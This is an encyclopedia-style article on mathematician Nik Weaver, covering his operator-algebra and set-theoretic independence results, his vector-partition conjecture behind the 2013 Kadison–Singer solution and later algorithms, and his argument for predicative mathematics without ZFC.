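# Nik Weaver: mathematician and logician

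## Career, books, and work joining operator algebras to set theory

Nik Weaver is an American mathematician who works in functional analysis, operator algebras and the foundations of mathematics, and was for many years a professor at Washington University in St. Louis. Weaver is best known among mathematicians for a conjecture about splitting sets of short vectors, through which others solved the Kadison–Singer problem in 2013. Weaver has also argued at length that mathematics needs no universe of sets, although several of Weaver's best-known theorems in operator algebras depend on axioms that go beyond ordinary set theory. In 2013, Weaver wrote a paper on agents that trust their own reasoning.

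Weaver earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1994 with the thesis *Lipschitz Spaces*, supervised by William George Bade, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Nik Weaver* page. He had also done graduate work at Harvard. By June 2006 his papers gave his affiliation as Washington University, where he supervised three students who received doctorates between 2006 and 2013. A biographical note from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI (2014), described him as a professor there whose main interests were functional analysis, quantization and foundations. The faculty list in the university's 2024–25 bulletin, Washington University in St. Louis' *Mathematics* (2024), dated 1 July 2024, does not include Weaver among the active or emeritus professors.

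### Operator algebras and formal systems

A Hilbert space is a vector space with an inner product, complete in the norm defined by that product. The standard infinite-dimensional example consists of all sequences of complex numbers whose squared absolute values have a finite sum. It is separable, which for a Hilbert space means that it has a countable orthonormal basis. A linear operator on a Hilbert space H is bounded if it stretches no vector by more than some fixed factor, and B(H) is the algebra of all such operators. One can picture them as infinite matrices, with addition, multiplication and adjoints (conjugate transposes). A C*-algebra is a complete normed algebra over the complex numbers with an adjoint operation satisfying ‖aa*‖ = ‖a‖². Up to isomorphism, the C*-algebras are exactly the subalgebras of B(H), for Hilbert spaces H, that are closed in norm and under adjoints. An important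 example is K(H), the algebra of compact operators, which are the norm limits of finite-rank operators.

A state is a linear functional f of norm 1 on a C*-algebra with f(a*a) ≥ 0 for every a. For example, each unit vector v in H gives the state A ↦ ⟨Av, v⟩ on B(H), which physicists would recognise as an expectation value. A pure state is one that is not a mixture of two others. Pure states correspond to irreducible representations, which are structure-preserving maps of the algebra into some B(K) that leave no closed subspace of K invariant except {0} and K itself. Two pure states are equivalent if some unitary element of the algebra carries one to the other, which happens exactly when their representations are unitarily equivalent.

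A formal system is a fixed list of axioms and inference rules whose proofs a machine can check. Peano arithmetic, the usual system for the natural numbers, has axioms for successor, addition and multiplication, and a principle of induction for every property its language can express. ZFC, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms with the axiom of choice, is the standard system for set theory, and nearly all ordinary mathematics can be carried out in it. A sentence is independent of ZFC if ZFC neither proves nor refutes it. The classic example is the continuum hypothesis (CH), the claim that no set is larger than the natural numbers but smaller than the real line. In symbols, 2^ℵ₀ = ℵ₁, where ℵ₁ is the first uncountable cardinal. Kurt Gödel showed that ZFC cannot refute CH. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that ZFC cannot prove it either, using forcing, a technique for adding new sets to a model of set theory.

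All such results have to assume that ZFC is consistent because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

The continuum hypothesis is useful to analysts because it lets them arrange all the operators on a separable Hilbert space in a transfinite list where each entry has only countably many predecessors. A construction that works down the list deals with only a separable algebra at each stage, and separable algebras are the ones that the strong theorems cover.

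### Books

*Lipschitz Algebras* (1999, with a much enlarged second edition in 2018) continues the subject of Weaver's thesis. A Lipschitz function is one whose values change at a bounded rate, and the book, written for researchers, uses the algebra of all such functions on a metric space to study the space. *Mathematical Quantization* (2001) is a graduate-level survey organised around the idea of replacing the sets of classical mathematics with Hilbert spaces and its functions with operators. It describes the versions of topology, measure, distance and symmetry that result.

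*Measure Theory and Functional Analysis* (2013) is a textbook for beginning graduate students. It keeps mostly to separable spaces, which makes the proofs more elementary and lets Weaver reach the spectral theory of operators sooner than most courses do. *Forcing for Mathematicians* (2014) explains Cohen's technique to people with no training in logic, starting from Peano arithmetic and ZFC. Its short chapters alternate between the method and its uses elsewhere in mathematics, including the three problems described below. *Truth and Assertibility* (2015), written for philosophers and logicians, discusses the paradoxes of truth and presents Weaver's logic of assertibility.

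### Naimark's problem

Mark Naimark noticed that K(H), the algebra of compact operators on a Hilbert space H, has only one irreducible representation up to unitary equivalence. In the 1950s he asked whether every C*-algebra with this property is K(H) for some H. Alex Rosenberg soon proved that this is true for separable algebras. In 1960 James Glimm proved that a separable algebra with no nontrivial closed ideals has either one irreducible representation or continuum many, up to equivalence. Specialists had reason to think that these theorems did not really need separability and that no counterexample existed. Akemann and Weaver constructed a counterexample in their 2004 paper *Consistency of a counterexample to Naimark's problem*.

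They build an algebra in ℵ₁ steps. Each stage A_α is separable and has a marked pure state f_α. At a typical step, they pick a pure state g_α not equivalent to f_α and enlarge the algebra so that both states extend uniquely and the two extensions are equivalent. The enlargement is a crossed product, formed by taking an automorphism ω of A_α such that g_α is equivalent to f_α∘ω and adjoining a unitary T with TxT* = ω(x) for x in A_α. T makes the two extensions equivalent. Akemann and Weaver proved that a pure state f extends uniquely to the crossed product exactly when f is inequivalent to f∘ωⁿ for every nonzero n, so ω must satisfy this condition for both f_α and g_α. A strengthened form of a theorem of Akitaka Kishimoto, Narutaka Ozawa and Shôichirô Sakai supplies such automorphisms.

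Each step makes only one pair of states equivalent, but a pure state at one stage may extend to the next in many ways. Ronald Jensen's diamond principle solves this problem. It follows from Gödel's axiom of constructibility, so it is consistent with ZFC, and it implies CH. The states can be represented by a tree of height and width ℵ₁, in which the vertices at level α stand for the states on A_α and a path down the tree stands for a state on the finished algebra. Under the diamond principle, one can select a single vertex at each level so that every path passes through many selected vertices. Akemann and Weaver use the selected vertices to choose the g_α. Any pure state on the finished algebra then agrees at some stage with the g_α chosen there, and so becomes equivalent to the marked state. The algebra is infinite-dimensional and has a unit, so it cannot be isomorphic to any K(H).

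ZFC cannot prove that the answer to Naimark's question is yes. Akemann and Weaver also showed that a counterexample must have at least 2^ℵ₀ generators. If the continuum hypothesis fails, ℵ₁ generators are therefore too few, so the existence of a counterexample with ℵ₁ generators is independent of ZFC. They presumed that the existence of any counterexample at all was also independent, but could not prove it.

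In *Can you take Akemann–Weaver's ◊ away?* (2020), Calderón and Farah showed that a weaker principle than diamond, which they wrote ◊^Cohen, yields a counterexample when combined with CH, even in some models where diamond fails. Their principle still involves guessing, but the construction can postpone a task after the guess that reveals it and complete it later using a generic object of the kind Cohen's forcing produces. They left open whether CH alone, or ZFC alone, is enough. The ZFC question was still open when *Naimark's Problem for graph C*-algebras and Leavitt path algebras* (2025) took up the search for classes of algebras that contain no counterexample.

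Tanaka (2026), in *A separably representable counterexample to Naimark's problem in ZFC*, settled the question by constructing a counterexample with no additional axiom, expanding an AI-assisted preliminary report of the same result. Akemann and Weaver's presumption was wrong, and the answer to Naimark's problem is no. Instead of building the algebra in ℵ₁ steps, Tanaka starts with one separable algebra, the CAR algebra, a limit of matrix algebras of size 2ⁿ. Tanaka picks one pure state from each equivalence class and, for all of these states at once, adjoins unitaries linking each one to a fixed reference state. The enlarged algebra has new pure states, which were always the obstacle. The new unitaries satisfy finite algebraic relations that persist in every representation, and Tanaka uses these relations to prove that every irreducible representation is equivalent to the original one.

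The 2004 independence theorem still holds, but Tanaka's algebra changes how to interpret it. The algebra's smallest dense subset has size 2^ℵ₀, which matches Akemann and Weaver's lower bound. A counterexample of size ℵ₁ therefore exists if and only if CH holds, so their theorem is more about the size of the continuum than about representations. Tanaka also corrected a remark in the 2004 paper that ruled out counterexamples acting on a separable Hilbert space. The new algebra acts faithfully on such a space, though Rosenberg's theorem rules out an irreducible action.

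### Automorphisms of the Calkin algebra

The Calkin algebra is the quotient B(H)/K(H) for a separable infinite-dimensional Hilbert space H, so two operators represent the same element when their difference is compact. An automorphism is inner if it has the form x ↦ u*xu for some unitary u in the algebra, and outer otherwise. All automorphisms of B(H) are inner. Lawrence Brown, Ronald Douglas and Peter Fillmore asked in 1977 whether the same is true of the Calkin algebra.

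In *The Calkin algebra has outer automorphisms* (2006), Phillips and Weaver proved that the Calkin algebra has outer automorphisms if the continuum hypothesis (CH) holds. They write the algebra as the union of a growing chain of ℵ₁ separable subalgebras and build an automorphism in stages, choosing a unitary that implements it on each subalgebra. Each successor step can be continued in at least two ways, so the construction branches ℵ₁ times and produces 2^ℵ₁ automorphisms. Under CH the Calkin algebra has only ℵ₁ unitaries, and therefore at most ℵ₁ inner automorphisms, so some of the automorphisms constructed are outer. Most of the work is in the limit stages, where a single unitary has to agree with infinitely many earlier ones. Phillips and Weaver adapted a method of Vladimir Manuilov and Klaus Thomsen to handle these stages, and had to bound the lengths of the paths joining successive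 unitaries so that the induction could continue.

They took the outline from a simpler object, the Boolean algebra of sets of natural numbers modulo finite sets. Under CH it has automorphisms that do not come from rearranging the numbers, but Saharon Shelah had built a model of set theory in which it has no such automorphisms. The parallel suggested that another axiom would reverse the answer for the Calkin algebra too. Farah (2007), in *All automorphisms of the Calkin algebra are inner*, proved this reversal from Todorcevic's Axiom, under which every open graph on a separable metric space either has an uncountable complete subgraph or splits into countably many parts with no edges inside them. Every model of ZFC has a forcing extension in which that axiom holds. The 1977 question is therefore fully independent of ZFC, which Naimark's turned out not to be. Koszmider (2026), in *Small masas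 of the Calkin algebra in the Cohen model*, calls it the most celebrated example of the Calkin algebra's sensitivity to set theory.

For larger Hilbert spaces, only one direction is known. In *All automorphisms of all Calkin algebras* (2010), Farah showed that the stronger Proper Forcing Axiom implies that every automorphism is inner, whatever the size of H. *A non-trivially non-trivial automorphism at an inaccessible cardinal* (2026) includes among its open questions whether a Calkin algebra on a nonseparable space can ever have an outer automorphism.

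Phillips and Weaver acknowledged that the automorphisms they constructed in 2006 cannot send the unilateral shift, which moves each basis vector to the next, to its adjoint. An automorphism that did so would be the interesting one for the work of Brown, Douglas and Fillmore, who had been classifying operators up to compact perturbation. Inner automorphisms cannot do it because they preserve the Fredholm index, which is −1 for the shift and +1 for its adjoint. The 2006 automorphisms cannot either, because each agrees with an inner one on any separable subalgebra. Farah noted in 2007 that even under CH nobody knew whether an automorphism sending the shift to its adjoint exists. Brian (2024) has since settled the Boolean counterpart in *Does P(ω)/fin know its right hand from its left?*, proving that under CH some automorphism of the Boolean algebra conjugates the shift to its inverse.

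### Pure states and maximal abelian subalgebras

A masa of B(H) is a maximal abelian self-adjoint subalgebra. Its members commute with one another, and no operator outside it commutes with them all. The operators that are diagonal in a given orthonormal basis form a masa, called atomic. A pure state on an abelian algebra is multiplicative, f(ab) = f(a)f(b), so it takes only the values 0 and 1 on projections. If one thinks of projections as yes–no measurements, a state that is pure on a masa assigns a definite outcome to every such measurement in it.

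According to *Classically normal pure states* (2007), Richard Kadison and Isadore Singer had suggested that every pure state on B(H) restricts to a pure state on some masa. Joel Anderson made the stronger conjecture that every pure state on B(H) is diagonalizable, meaning that it has the form f(A) = lim_U ⟨Aeₙ, eₙ⟩ for some orthonormal basis (eₙ) and some ultrafilter U on the natural numbers. The ultrafilter assigns a limit to every bounded sequence, so f(A) is the limit of the diagonal entries of A along U. Anderson proved that every f of this form is a pure state.

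Under CH both ideas fail. In *Not all pure states on B(H) are diagonalizable*, Akemann and Weaver used CH to construct a pure state whose restriction to every masa is impure. CH implies that B(H) has only ℵ₁ operators and ℵ₁ masas, so one can list both and build the state in ℵ₁ steps, making its restriction to one masa impure at each step. Suppose that a pure state f that vanishes on the compact operators has been defined on a separable subalgebra, and that M is the next masa on the list. An earlier result of Anderson gives an infinite-rank projection p such that pap = f(a)p, up to a compact operator, for every a in the subalgebra. M contains a projection q that, up to compact operators, neither contains p nor is orthogonal to it. In an irreducible representation of the Calkin algebra, one can then choose a unit vector in the range of p that is neither in the range of q nor orthogonal to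 it. The state given by this vector extends f and takes a value strictly between 0 and 1 at q, so its restriction to M is not pure.

Akemann and Weaver thought it was probably also consistent that every pure state is pure on some atomic masa. They pointed out that a positive solution to the Kadison–Singer problem would make this claim equivalent to Anderson's conjecture. The positive solution came in 2013, but *A non-diagonalizable pure state* (2020) then refuted Anderson's conjecture in ZFC, and the claim with it, so here too the expected independence did not hold. The state built under CH still has a stronger property, because it is not pure on any masa, atomic or non-atomic.

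In the same paper, Akemann and Weaver use a short counting argument to show that B(H) has 2^ℵ₀ masas and the Calkin algebra has 2^(2^ℵ₀), so most masas of the Calkin algebra do not come from B(H). The possible sizes of the Calkin algebra's masas depend on the axioms of set theory. Koszmider showed that after enough Cohen reals are added to a model of CH, the Calkin algebra has masas with dense subsets smaller than the continuum, whereas Martin's axiom rules out such masas.

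### Quantum relations

The programme of *Mathematical Quantization* also led to work that needs no extra axioms. A relation on a set X is a set of ordered pairs of elements of X. Weaver, partly with Greg Kuperberg, looked for the counterpart when a von Neumann algebra M (a C*-algebra of operators closed in a weaker topology) replaces X. They defined a quantum relation as a weak*-closed linear space V of operators such that aVb lies in V whenever a and b commute with everything in M. If M is the algebra of bounded functions on X, acting as diagonal matrices, V is determined by which matrix entries may be nonzero, and this is an ordinary relation on X. A quantum graph is a quantum relation that contains the identity and the adjoint of each of its members. Runyao Duan, Simone Severini and Andreas Winter reached the same objects from information theory, where V describes which inputs a noisy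 quantum channel can confuse, and the counterpart of an independent set of vertices is a quantum error-correcting code. Weaver later proved a version of Ramsey's theorem for quantum graphs on matrix algebras. For each k, if the matrices are large enough, there is a rank-k projection P for which PVP is either one-dimensional, which makes P a code, or the full algebra of k × k matrices.

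## The vector-partition conjecture that led to the Kadison–Singer solution

Weaver's best-known work also needs no axioms beyond ZFC. In 1959 Richard Kadison and Isadore Singer considered the algebra of operators that are diagonal in a fixed orthonormal basis of a separable Hilbert space H. They asked whether every pure state on this algebra has only one extension to a pure state on B(H). At least one extension always exists, because one can discard the off-diagonal entries of an operator and apply the state to what remains.

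### From pure states to finite matrices

Two extensions of the same state can differ only on operators with zero diagonal, so uniqueness means that every extension f vanishes on these operators. Suppose A has zero diagonal, and diagonal projections Q₁, …, Q_r sum to the identity and satisfy ‖Q_jAQ_j‖ ≤ ε‖A‖ for each j. A pure state on the diagonal operators takes only the values 0 and 1 on projections, so f(Q_j) = 1 for exactly one j. For that j, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives f(A) = f(Q_jAQ_j), so |f(A)| ≤ ε‖A‖. If such projections exist for every ε > 0, then f(A) = 0.

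Cutting up a matrix like this is called paving. Joel Anderson's 1979 paving conjecture is that for every ε > 0 there is a number r such that every finite matrix with zero diagonal has a paving of this kind with r projections. The number r may depend on ε but not on the size of the matrix. The conjecture is equivalent to a positive answer to the 1959 question. Since it concerns only finite matrices, forcing cannot change its truth, so this problem, unlike the one about automorphisms of the Calkin algebra, cannot depend on the continuum hypothesis.

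In 1991 Charles Akemann and Anderson reduced the problem to orthogonal projection matrices, those with P² = P* = P. They conjectured that there are constants ε, δ > 0 such that, whenever the diagonal entries of P are all at most δ, some diagonal projection Q makes both ‖QPQ‖ and ‖(I − Q)P(I − Q)‖ at most 1 − ε. This appears much weaker than paving, since two pieces are enough and any fixed bound below 1 will do. They proved that the conjecture would still imply a positive solution to the Kadison–Singer problem, although deriving the result about pure states takes some serious operator theory.

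### Weaver's formulation

Weaver, in *The Kadison-Singer problem in discrepancy theory*, written in 2002 and published in 2004, turned the question into one about lists of vectors. For a whole number r ≥ 2, Conjecture KS_r says that there are constants N ≥ 2 and ε > 0 with the following property. Take any finite list of vectors v₁, …, vₙ in Cᵏ, each of length at most 1, such that

Σᵢ |⟨u, vᵢ⟩|² ≤ N for every unit vector u.

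Then one can divide the list into r parts so that, for each part X_j,

Σ_{i in X_j} |⟨u, vᵢ⟩|² ≤ N − ε for every unit vector u.

The sum measures how much weight the vectors carry in the direction u. The conjecture is that the vectors can always be partitioned so that no part carries nearly all of the permitted weight in any direction. The difficulty is that the same N and ε must work for every number of vectors n and every dimension k.

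Weaver proved that the Kadison–Singer problem has a positive answer if and only if KS_r holds for some r. To prove the "if" direction, let P be a projection matrix whose diagonal entries are at most 1/N, and set vᵢ = √N·Peᵢ, where the eᵢ are the standard basis vectors. Then ‖vᵢ‖² is N times the i-th diagonal entry of P, so it is at most 1. For a unit vector u in the range of P, ⟨u, Peᵢ⟩ = ⟨u, eᵢ⟩, so the total weight in the direction u is exactly N. KS_r then gives a partition into sets X₁, …, X_r, each with weight at most N − ε in every such direction. If Q_j is the diagonal projection onto the coordinates in X_j, this bound becomes ‖Q_jPQ_j‖ ≤ 1 − ε/N, which is the r-part version of what Akemann and Anderson needed.

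For the converse, suppose that KS_r fails for every r. Weaver takes a counterexample with N = r and ε = 1, adds vectors until the weight is the same in every direction, and uses them to construct a projection matrix with small diagonal entries. However one divides this matrix into r pieces, some piece has norm above 1 − 1/N. Subtracting the diagonal changes the norms little, so letting N = r grow produces matrices that violate the paving conjecture.

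If N were allowed to be 1, an orthonormal basis would be a counterexample. Its total weight is 1 in every direction, but whichever part receives e₁ already has weight 1 in the direction e₁, so splitting does not reduce the maximum. Each vector therefore has to be small compared with the total. In one dimension, this condition is enough. The vectors are numbers with squared sizes of at most 1, and putting each into whichever of two piles is currently lighter keeps the piles within 1 of each other. Neither pile then exceeds (N + 1)/2, which is 1.5 for N = 2. In higher dimensions this rule fails because the pile that is lighter in one direction may be heavier in another.

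### What Weaver could prove

A partition into two parts can be described by giving the vectors in one part a plus sign and those in the other a minus sign. The question is then how large the signed sum of weights must be. This is the usual setting of discrepancy theory, which studies how evenly a collection can be divided when many measurements must balance at once. Three known theorems gave Weaver partial results. The Beck–Fiala theorem provides signs that keep the signed sum at most 2 in each direction of one fixed orthonormal basis, but it does not bound the sum in other directions. A theorem of Jack Edmonds and Ray Fulkerson on partitioning vectors into spanning sets gives two parts whose total weights are both strictly below N in every direction, but the margin may shrink as the number of vectors grows. A vector-balancing theorem of Wojciech Banaszczyk bounds the signed sum in every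 direction, but the bound depends on the dimension.

Weaver also found a limit on how even a split can be. In the paper's example, every choice of signs leaves a signed sum of at least about √(N/2) in some direction, so an error of order √N is unavoidable in general. He thought probabilistic methods would probably give more, but had not managed to make them work.

In *The Kadison-Singer Problem in Discrepancy Theory, II* (March 2013), Weaver proved half of the desired conclusion with a technique from Nikhil Srivastava's thesis. Srivastava had developed it for sparsification, which replaces a large sum of simple matrices with a short one that behaves almost identically. Weaver showed that if m vectors each have squared length 1/N and their total weight is 1 in every direction, then for any n < m, one can choose n of them whose total weight in every direction is at most n/m + O(1/√N).

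The method adds one vector at a time. Let T be the matrix for which ⟨Tu, u⟩ is the total weight of the vectors chosen so far in the direction u, and let a be a strict upper bound on its eigenvalues. The quantity Tr((aI − T)⁻¹) becomes very large when any eigenvalue approaches this bound. Weaver raises the bound by a fixed amount at each step and shows, by averaging over the unused vectors, that at least one of them can be added without increasing this quantity. Song, Xu and Zhang, in *Faster Algorithm for One-Sided Kadison-Singer via Furthest-Neighbor Search*, later sped up the search for such a vector.

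Choosing half of the vectors in this way ensures that the chosen half is not too heavy in any direction, but it may still have almost no weight in a few directions, where the other half has nearly all of it. Weaver did not think that a greedy method of this kind could prevent this, because the only remaining vectors that would add weight in those directions might also push the largest eigenvalue above the allowed bound. An example from Nets Katz showed that smallness alone would not help, so a proof of KS_2 would have to use the geometry of vectors. The example uses 2N functions on the collection of all N-element subsets of {1, …, 2N}, where the i-th function is 1/N on the subsets that contain i and 0 elsewhere. The functions add up to 1 at every point, but any N or fewer of them add up to 0 somewhere, and any N or more add up to 1 somewhere.

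### The 2013 proof

The full result came in June 2013. Marcus, Spielman and Srivastava (2014), in *Interlacing Families II*, the revised text of that proof, take vectors with squared length at most δ and total weight exactly 1 in every direction. They prove that, for every r, one can divide the vectors into r parts whose weight in every direction is at most

(1/√r + √δ)².

A perfectly even division would give 1/r, and the bound approaches this value as the vectors get shorter. For r = 2 and δ = 1/18, the bound is (1/√2 + 1/(3√2))² = 16/18 = 8/9. Multiplying by 18 restores Weaver's scaling, in which vectors of length at most 1 with total weight 18 split into two parts, each of weight at most 16, so KS_2 holds with N = 18 and ε = 2. For general N, the bound on each part is N/2 + √(2N) + 1, which first drops below N at N = 12.

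Marcus and colleagues choose the partition at random. They take r copies of the space and put each vector, multiplied by √r, into a randomly chosen copy. The sum of the resulting rank-one matrices is the identity on average, and a partition is good if the largest eigenvalue of its sum is small. Standard inequalities for random matrices show that this eigenvalue is usually at most a multiple of the logarithm of the number of vectors, but that bound is too weak. Marcus and colleagues prove a bound of (1 + √(rδ))² that holds only with positive probability, which is enough to show that a good partition exists.

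To find that positive probability, they work with characteristic polynomials, whose roots are the eigenvalues. They average the polynomial over all the random choices and bound the largest root of the average. Averaging polynomials usually destroys information about their roots. For example, the polynomials with roots {0, 1} and {4, 5} average to x² − 5x + 10, which has no real roots. This problem does not arise if the polynomials have a common interlacing, meaning that the roots of a single polynomial of one degree lower fit between the roots of each of them. The polynomials with roots {0, 3} and {1, 4} have this property, and their average, x² − 4x + 2, has largest root 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41. At least one of the two original polynomials must have a largest root no greater than that, and the first does, with largest root 3.

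Marcus and colleagues fix the random choices one vector at a time. For each possible placement of the next vector, they average the polynomials over all the ways of placing the remaining vectors. They prove that these averages have a common interlacing, so some placement does not increase the largest root. Once the last vector is placed, the largest root is the largest eigenvalue for an actual partition. The interlacing property follows from the theory of real stable polynomials, which extends the idea of having only real roots to several variables. Finally, they bound the largest root of the initial average using a many-variable form of the barrier in Weaver's March paper. The two barriers are closely related, since Tr((aI − T)⁻¹) is the derivative of the logarithm of det(aI − T) with respect to a.

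Weaver formulated the conjecture and obtained a partial result before Marcus, Spielman and Srivastava proved it. The three thank Gil Kalai for making them aware of the Kadison–Singer problem and for pointing out that paving resembled the sparsification theorem that Spielman and Srivastava had proved with Joshua Batson. They also thank Batson for discussing this connection with them at the start of the work. Weaver described the conjecture as equivalent to one that Akemann and Anderson had made in 1991, but Weaver's version could be read without any knowledge of operator algebras.

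The problem can also be solved without Weaver's reduction. The same paper proves Anderson's paving conjecture directly from the theorem on vectors, using a reduction by Peter Casazza and others, and the paving conjecture implies the result on pure states by the elementary argument given earlier. For self-adjoint matrices the proof needs (6/ε)⁴ pieces, which is 20,736 for ε = 1/2. In general, at least 1/ε² pieces are necessary.

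### Finding the split

The 2013 proof shows that a good partition exists, but following it directly to find one requires computing averages over exponentially many ways to place the remaining vectors. Marcus and colleagues left open the problem of finding an efficient algorithm. The best general algorithm before 2026, by Nima Anari and others, took roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) time for n vectors.

In September 2026 several groups found polynomial-time algorithms. In *Kadison-Singer in Deterministic Polynomial Time*, Ezeunala and Jiang (2026) replace each sign by a number xᵢ between −1 and 1. They start every xᵢ at 0 and move them until each reaches −1 or 1. A potential function, computable by semidefinite programming, stays above the norm of the signed sum throughout. It includes an allowance for each sign, proportional to (1 − xᵢ²)^(1/3), which vanishes when xᵢ reaches an endpoint. If the allowance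 for some xᵢ is large enough to cover the effect of moving xᵢ to an endpoint, the algorithm can make that move. Ezeunala and Jiang prove that if no allowance is large enough, a small step based on the potential's slope or curvature will lower the potential. Two linked constraints control the largest and smallest eigenvalues together, which Weaver's greedy method could not do.

Kathuria (2026), in *A Walk From Free Probability to Matrix Discrepancy II*, uses a similar walk with a potential taken from free probability, the theory of non-commuting random variables. Each curvature step is perpendicular to the current point, so it moves the point away from the centre of the cube whichever direction the algorithm takes. The running time assumes exact real arithmetic, whereas Ezeunala and Jiang work with rational input. Kathuria has also formalised the main discrepancy theorems in the proof-checking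 language Lean. A sequel, *A Walk From Free Probability to Matrix Discrepancy III* (2026), handles matrices of higher rank, where all the directions in one matrix must share a sign. Its bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the rank.

Jadbabaie, Saberi and Sra (2026), in *Kadison-Singer partitions and Bilu-Linial graph signings in polynomial time*, modify Ezeunala and Jiang's potential and choose the steps differently. Their constant is much smaller and does not depend on the rank of the matrices. The proof uses a computer only to check one inequality in exact integer arithmetic. The paper also gives a different, randomised algorithm for a related problem about networks. Yonatan Bilu and Nathan Linial conjectured that one can put a sign on every edge of a graph in which each vertex has Δ edges so that all eigenvalues of the signed adjacency matrix have size at most 2√(Δ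 − 1). The algorithm achieves this bound for bipartite graphs and comes within a factor of √2 for other graphs.

Some of the papers bound the norm of the signed sum, and others bound the distance of each part from half the total, which is exactly half that norm. The table gives both bounds in units of √δ, for vectors of squared length at most δ = 1/N and total weight 1. Its last column gives the smallest whole number N for which the guarantee is better than making no split.

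| Result | Signed sum | Error per part | Smallest useful N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and colleagues (existence only) | 2.83√δ + 2δ | 1.41√δ + δ | 12 |
| Kathuria | 35√δ | 17.5√δ | 1,226 |
| Ezeunala and Jiang | 13√δ | 6.5√δ | 170 |
| Jadbabaie and colleagues | 3.37√δ | 1.69√δ | 12 |
| Song and Yue | 3.3443√δ | 1.67√δ | 12 |

In the example with N = 18, the constant 13 gives an upper bound of about 36.6 on the weight of each part, which is useless because the total weight is only 18. The constant 3.37 gives about 16.2, very close to the existence theorem's 16. Zhao Song and Song Yue's constant, reported by Jadbabaie and colleagues, is slightly better but applies only to the rank-one case, which is the case needed for Weaver's conjecture.

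Vagnozzi (2026), in *Hardness of algorithmic Kadison-Singer problem from approximate hypergraph colouring*, cites a result of Song and Yue that the smallest constant for which good signs always exist is between 2 and 2.176. Some lists of vectors have much better splits, but finding them can be hard. Daniel Spielman and Peng Zhang, and independently Ben Jourdan, Peter Macgregor and He Sun, showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether a list has signs that achieve certain small constants, below 1/2 and 1/(2√2) for signed sums, so no polynomial-time algorithm can decide this unless P = NP.

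In November 2026 Vagnozzi raised the threshold to constants c arbitrarily close to 1. For such c, it is NP-hard even to distinguish lists that split perfectly, with signed sum 0, from lists whose every signed sum is at least c√δ. The proof encodes a colouring problem for hypergraphs, whose edges join r vertices instead of two. Each vertex becomes a group of vectors, and the average sign in the group gives the vertex one of three colours. If the hypergraph has no valid 3-colouring, some edge has all its vertices in one colour, which forces a large signed sum in the corresponding direction. The constant is about 0.61 for r = 4 and 0.99 for r = 100. Vagnozzi first proved the theorem by assuming an unproved conjecture. He then learned from ChatGPT, which was proofreading the manuscript, of a published theorem on hypergraph colouring that made the assumption unnecessary.

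## Mathematics without set theory, and the logic of assertibility

Weaver's conjecture is about finite lists of vectors, but several of Weaver's other theorems assume the continuum hypothesis. Weaver sees no reason to believe in a universe of sets where that hypothesis could be true or false, and has argued since 2005 that mathematicians should stop treating ZFC as their foundation.

### The case against ZFC

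In *Is set theory indispensable?*, Weaver (2009) first considers what sets are. Textbooks often compare a set to a flock of pigeons, but unlike a set, a flock can be overhead. A set containing one pigeon also differs from the pigeon, although it is hard to say how. Numbers are easier to explain, because five apples are an instance of the number 5. Weaver concludes that one can regard every statement of arithmetic as definitely true or false without believing in abstract objects, whereas statements about sets seem to require such objects.

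Set theory also has to avoid paradoxes such as the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. The usual explanation is that sets form in stages, each from members that already exist, so the paradoxical set never appears. Weaver's strongest argument is that ZFC does not fit this explanation, because its power set axiom supplies all the subsets of any given set in one step. For example, one set of natural numbers, S, contains each n for which the n-th sentence in a fixed list of the sentences of second-order arithmetic is true. These sentences can refer to all natural numbers and all sets of natural numbers, so deciding whether one is true may require going through every set of numbers, including S. S is therefore available only once all sets of numbers are, and nobody can build the power set of the natural numbers from members that already exist. Henri Poincaré and Bertrand Russell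 rejected circular definitions of this kind, a position called predicativism.

Weaver argues that consistency is not enough to justify ZFC, in reply to anyone who does not believe in sets but defends it as a useful formal system that is probably consistent. If ZFC is consistent, so is ZFC together with the false statement "ZFC is inconsistent". That system proves that a program searching for a contradiction in ZFC will eventually halt, when in fact it never will. A foundation should at least be right about which programs halt. Weaver thinks ZFC more likely than not proves some false statement of arithmetic, though he has no example. He argues that a system so much stronger than arithmetic needs a special reason to be trusted, and that people who do not believe in sets have no good one.

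W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam defended set theory in a different way, arguing that science cannot do without mathematics and that the success of science therefore supports set theory. The logician Solomon Feferman answered that scientists do not need most of set theory. Nearly all the mathematics they use fits into systems such as ACA₀, which proves nothing about natural numbers that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. Weaver extends this answer to mainstream mathematics as a whole, with an example from operator algebras. The dual of a complete normed space consists of its continuous linear functionals. The dual of K(H), the compact operators, is the space of trace-class operators, whose dual is B(H). The dual of B(H) is an obscure space with no standard notation. Predicative mathematics can form duals only of separable spaces, so it can form B(H) but not the dual of B(H), which working analysts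 seldom use either.

In *Mathematical conceptualism*, Weaver adds that questions about nonseparable objects tend to have pathological or undecidable answers, and cites his own experience with Naimark's problem. Tanaka's 2026 counterexample needs only ZFC, so that problem's answer now counts as pathological rather than undecidable.

### Analysis in a countable universe

Weaver's alternative, conceptualism, accepts any construction that one can picture completely, even if nobody could physically carry it out. It allows running through all the natural numbers but not through all sets of natural numbers, because nobody has a clear idea of how to generate all those sets, although one can recognise such a set when given one. Weaver therefore calls the natural numbers a set, and the collection of all sets of natural numbers only a class.

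In *Analysis in J_2*, Weaver develops ordinary analysis inside J₂, a concrete countable structure from a hierarchy that Ronald Jensen introduced. The hierarchy's first level, J₁, contains the sets that one can build from the empty set in finitely many steps. To form J₂, one adds J₁ itself to the members of J₁ and closes the result under nine simple operations, such as pairing, difference and union. If x is in J₂, so is every subset of x definable by a formula whose variables range over x.

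The real line shows how this works. The natural numbers and the rationals are sets in J₂. A real number is a Dedekind cut, meaning a set of rationals that contains everything below each of its members, has no greatest member, and is neither empty nor all of the rationals. Only cuts that belong to J₂ count as real numbers there. The square root of 2 is the set of rationals q with q < 0 or q² < 2, which is definable and therefore in J₂. The least upper bound of a bounded set of reals is the union of the cuts, which is also in J₂ because union is a permitted operation. Addition, multiplication, sines and exponentials all work, and every sequence in [0, 1] has a convergent subsequence.

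J₂ has only countably many members, so its real line is countable when viewed from outside. The line is still uncountable within J₂, because Cantor's diagonal argument turns any list of reals that belongs to J₂ into another real in J₂ that the list omits. The real line is therefore a proper class, and every bounded set of reals has a least upper bound, but some bounded classes of reals do not.

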